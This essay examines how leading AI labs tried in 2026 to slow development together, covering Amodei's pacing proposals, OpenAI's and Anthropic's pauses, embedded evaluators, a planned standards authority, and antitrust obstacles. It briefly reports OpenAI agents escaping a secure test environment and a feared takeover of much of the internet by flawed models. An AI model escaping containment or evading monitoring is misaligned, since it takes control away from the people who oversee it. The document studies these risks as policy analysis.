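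No member is publicly known to have delayed a model, limited a product or lost a sale because of a promise it made through the Forum. Smaller sacrifices, such as a lab withholding a feature after a rival's warning, could easily stay hidden in a confidential channel. A long delay to a major model would be harder to hide, and a company that had waited because of a promise to its rivals would have good reason to advertise it. The lack of public cases therefore probably means that members have sacrificed very little to keep such promises.

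None of the Forum's published rules requires members to hold back a model, so they haven't had such a promise to keep or break. Over three years of cooperation on information, grants and testing methods, the companies have built a working channel and their people have come to know each other. This cooperation is little evidence of what a member would do if keeping its word meant letting another member release first.

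## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development together

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publicly discuss slowing the development of their models, which the Frontier Model Forum had never required of them. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on can lose customers, staff and investors. The events of that year are therefore a harder test of cooperation than anything in the Forum's record, though most of them took place within a few months.

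### From a dropped pledge to a delayed model

In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause on its own. By June, it was raising the possibility of a pause that several labs would agree on and verify, as Felstead noted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. The employees' letter followed in July.

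Amodei then published an essay on 12 September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their own successors, and which he thought had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The other is the breach at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

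1. Each lab lets independent evaluators work inside it.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not require a lab to slow down.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the labs should pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, but The National reported that he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, so he probably no longer decided when Google released a model.

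None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed, date or model. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Without such evaluators, rivals would struggle to tell whether a company was pacing itself.

The table sorts the year's main acts by what they required of the companies.

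| Date in 2026 | Act | Words, promise or cost |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic removes its pledge to pause alone | A promise withdrawn |
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies ask for work on tools to slow development | Words |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree | Words |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI say they will admit independent evaluators | Promises |
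| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A cost that one company bore alone |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promises |
| By 26 October | Anthropic decides to delay training its next model | A cost that one company bore alone |
| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris call, without Google or Meta | Words |
| 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits for every leading lab, and Anthropic adopts a short waiting period | Words, and one promise |
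| 3 December | The accord's signatories accept deadlines | More specific promises |
| 4 December | Several companies back the Dumfries House Principles in London | Words |

According to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the six signatories agreed to hire an auditor, set internal standards, and publish a roadmap by 31 December for technical controls on their models. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The December deadlines at least gave outsiders something to check, but a company can publish a roadmap on time without slowing AI development.

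The London principles were less demanding. One of the ten describes prudence at the frontier as common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), and none is meant to prescribe regulation.

### What the two pauses cost

OpenAI paused in September after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. It later said the pause had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That is plausible, but a company whose models keep escaping also has selfish reasons to stop and fix them, such as avoiding lawsuits.

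Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its own delay. It had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment (behaving as its makers intend) and better protection against theft. It therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

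Smaller research projects continued during the delay and made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers may set the company back more than the six-week delay, since they could slow several future models.

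Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so nobody can confirm that the company postponed anything. But it notes in the same post that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it in his essay. The company may have been responding to September's exchange between the labs or to OpenAI's pause, but neither the prospectus nor the essay is known to state this.

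A longer delay had attracted less attention. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic made one of its largest known sacrifices just after removing its pledge to make one. This is a reason not to judge companies only by their promises, although the account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive.

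Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is a repost and not a strong source. At least the last model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out in the month when Anthropic had planned to start training. Google said Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents.

Google must have started work on Neon long before November, because a company finishes most of a model's training well before the launch. These releases are therefore not evidence that Google took advantage of the delay. Anthropic also released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The date on which each rival started to train its next model would better show whether it followed Anthropic's example, but labs seldom publish that date.

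### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an independent specialist who works inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Constantin reports that Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. In Amodei's plan, evaluators report incidents, check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

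Evaluators could partly replace trust between rivals. Suppose two labs have each promised to wait six weeks before training a new model. A delegate from one lab would normally have to rely on the word of her counterpart, who might not know what his own executives were doing. An evaluator at his lab could look at the training schedule, talk to the engineers and confirm that training had not started. The delegate would have to trust the evaluator, but she would not need to judge whether her counterpart or his chief executive was trustworthy.

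This also leaves labs with much less to gain by cheating, because a breach that might have stayed hidden for a year could come to light within days. Like the non-profit that handles airlines' safety data, an evaluator could confirm that a lab had waited without telling rivals how the lab's model works.

People with inside access can already learn things that outsiders can't. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was asking its industry to slow down. But the estimate compares two years, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic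 changed course after September.

Evaluators may be getting less access than they were promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but writes that the labs have not shown evaluators everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. A lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, but training is also where it could most easily break a promise to slow down, so evaluators who can't see the training may miss the most important breaches.

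Socialisation could also weaken the arrangement. Evaluators who share an office with a lab's staff for years meet several of the conditions for persuasion and might come to see the lab's problems as its employees do. They also depend on the lab's permission to be there. One remedy, based on the nuclear institute's mix of permanent and borrowed inspectors, is to rotate the evaluators, although each new one would have to learn how the lab works.

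Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't reassure either company about Google, Meta or xAI. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House accord called for similar steps across the whole industry. The deadlines that followed require an external auditor. An auditor who visits for only a few weeks may be gone when a launch date suddenly changes, while an embedded evaluator would still be there.

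### Two kinds of speed limit

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that would apply to every leading lab. Anthropic's main new proposal would limit how quickly a model can help build the next one.

Anthropic has started to apply a mild version of this rule to itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research that would make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped design its successor.

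If a lab produces a new leading model every three months, the 14-day rule lets it use each one in this research for about eleven weeks before the next arrives. A 90-day rule would bar each model from the research until its successor was almost ready. The lab could continue the research with older models, but they would be one generation out of date.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. It promised to publish its own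 progress on this combined measure despite the commercial sensitivity, Free Press Journal reports.

If every lab regularly reported its models' perplexity, each would have some idea of how fast its rivals were moving. But the figures are comparable only if the labs test their models on the same text in the same way, and a lab could hide its speed by reporting figures for an older model.

A waiting period is easier to define but harder to observe, because research happens in private. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could help with both problems. The two companies would also have to choose between their proposals or combine them, which could take months even if both want a limit.

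### A standards authority without the government

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could settle such arguments. In July Hassabis called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

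Stan lists three functions for the new body, based on other outlets' reports:

- It would set standards for testing models before release.
- It would set standards for reporting safety incidents.
- It would certify outside auditors.

In September, some accounts described the companies as exploring the idea, while others described them as pushing ahead with it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. By early December, the companies had not announced the authority's launch.

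FINRA, the body it is modeled on, has powers that the AI companies can't easily copy. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and a firm without membership loses most of its business. But an AI company that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models.

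Stan reports that the three companies' earlier plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without legal backing, the authority would need another way to discourage companies from leaving. Large customers or insurers might require its approval, much as the nuclear plants' insurer requires INPO membership or equivalent oversight.

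The authority's membership and powers were also unsettled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only expected members known to have helped plan it, and without Meta and xAI it would lack two signatories of the White House accord. Nobody had set out its enforcement powers, so it was unclear whether it could delay a model that failed a test or only publish the result. The founders would also have to decide how much say to give later members, who might otherwise face the kind of inner circle that has broken up other alliances.

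The accord's signatories have to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, and the authority will probably not be certifying anyone by then. Each company would then choose its first auditor without certification. If the authority later sets strict standards, it may have to reject auditors that its own founders have already hired.

### Leads, listings and outsiders

OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In its November statement, it argues that shared standards are essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A company could make this argument only because it fears being left behind, or because it wants its rivals to slow down first.

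Even the labs that support pacing set limits on it. Amodei thinks a full halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies in a US agreement would therefore face competition from companies outside it, which was one of the two problems that most often broke up cartels.

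Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November. Tech Trenches reports that its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. If the company delays a model, its chief executive now also has to explain the decision to public shareholders, who can sell their shares.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Some of the rise came from funds that had to buy the shares because a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day. But if investors do come to see caution as a strength, a delay will cost a developer less and be weaker evidence of sacrifice.

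The listing could also help rivals trust the company's statements, because they can now read documents in which a false claim may bring legal penalties, rather than relying on blog posts. OpenAI and Anthropic would understand each other's plans somewhat better if both had to publish such documents, but prospectuses and annual reports appear too rarely for rivals to catch most breaches in time.

Some influential firms doubt there is a reason to slow down. Nvidia signed the accord, but two weeks earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called warnings about AI destroying humanity irresponsible and said they had no scientific basis, The Straits Times reported. Nvidia sells the chips on which most labs train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales, though Huang may still be sincere. Meetings about how to share the burden of a slowdown are unlikely to persuade someone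 who thinks it unnecessary.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once a few people have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. If he is right, rivals can copy each other's safety practices without trusting each other or belonging to the same body.

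This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the value of the staff they attract. A lab can cheaply give a few evaluators desks and laptops, but matching a rival's six-week delay is a much bigger sacrifice, and the lab might attract more researchers by being the first to build a remarkable model.

### The charge of writing rules to suit themselves

The day after Amodei's first essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that the dominant US labs were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but his objection was about who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. That is consistent with his argument, since Cohere could take part in Paris but was not among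 the three labs planning the standards authority.

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is similar. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. It illustrates the charge with drug companies that design an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheaper copies. In AI, the equivalent would be a testing rule that stopped developers from releasing free models that compete with Claude or ChatGPT.

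Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also worries about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks Amodei has thought carefully about how to control AI but has given almost no thought to how to control the officials who could switch it off.

Some of Amodei's other proposals are hard to reconcile with simple self-interest. In passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every safety rule. A company that wanted only protection would normally ask for a single lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits.

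President Trump has made nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. He questioned why AI leaders would ask for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule that ruined the leading labs could hardly also secure their dominance, but a rule can help the labs that ask for it in less obvious ways. For example, if every lab has to slow down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead for longer.

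The critics may therefore be right about some motives even if the proposals would make AI safer. The details of a rule are a better guide to whom it would burden than its author's sincerity. For example, a waiting period for only the most capable models would mostly burden the companies proposing it, while a licence required of every developer would mostly burden smaller ones. A practical answer to Gomez's question of who takes part is to give real votes on the standards to companies outside the core group and to people who work for none of the companies.

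### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

US competition law bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), so companies can't defend them by pointing to good intentions. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition.

An agreement to limit output usually falls into the stricter category, because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. A joint slowdown in AI looks similar, because customers would keep paying for their subscriptions but wait longer for the better models that competition would have produced.

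Four subscribers made this argument in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying users across the United States. They claim that the companies reached their agreement largely in public on 12 September, through the essay and the replies to it, including Musk's three-word post.

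The plaintiffs still have much to prove. A company does not break competition law merely by deciding to slow itself down, and praising a rival's essay is different from promising to do what it recommends. In mid-November, a federal judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case but did not decide whether an agreement existed (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce US competition law, also opened an inquiry into the leading labs in 2026.

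Good intentions might not help much even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe structures. The court ruled that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI labs that agreed to slow down would need to show more than that racing is dangerous, even if that is true.

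Amodei acknowledged the difficulty in September, when he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said that officials would not have to attend. Altman replied that the labs could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because they may refer to different activities. A lab can decide on its own to admit evaluators, and rivals can jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development. Even the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Joint safety tests and warnings about dangerous flaws carry some legal risk, but the companies could argue that these help customers. A private promise such as "we will wait until March if you do" carries the most risk.

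*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation could deter joint testing and information sharing even when they would clearly benefit the public. An article in Lawfare suggests several remedies. Congress could create a safe harbour, which describes what companies can do without fear of prosecution, or extend the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The enforcement agencies could also say that they will judge sincere safety research by the rule of reason.

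Opponents fear what else the companies would discuss. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. The sugar refiners' meetings support his concern, since they settled honest misunderstandings but also kept prices high. A narrow exemption for sharing test results would be easier to police than one for agreeing on release dates, but it would exclude the agreements that matter most for slowing development.

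The labs can't ask the European Union for a waiver either. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin reports, so companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. Since then, the EU has written only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. A US waiver would not protect the labs in Europe, where they sell the same models.

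A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of relying on its rivals' promises. Amodei's proposals of 30 November call for this kind of law. But Trump has dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", and Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

Competition law also makes cooperation harder to detect. A lab that publicly said it was delaying a model in return for a rival's delay would give the plaintiffs evidence, so its lawyers would probably advise it to describe the delay as its own decision. Anthropic described its six-week delay that way. Nothing suggests that the description is untrue, but the company would have had good reason to say the same thing if it had been keeping a promise to a rival.
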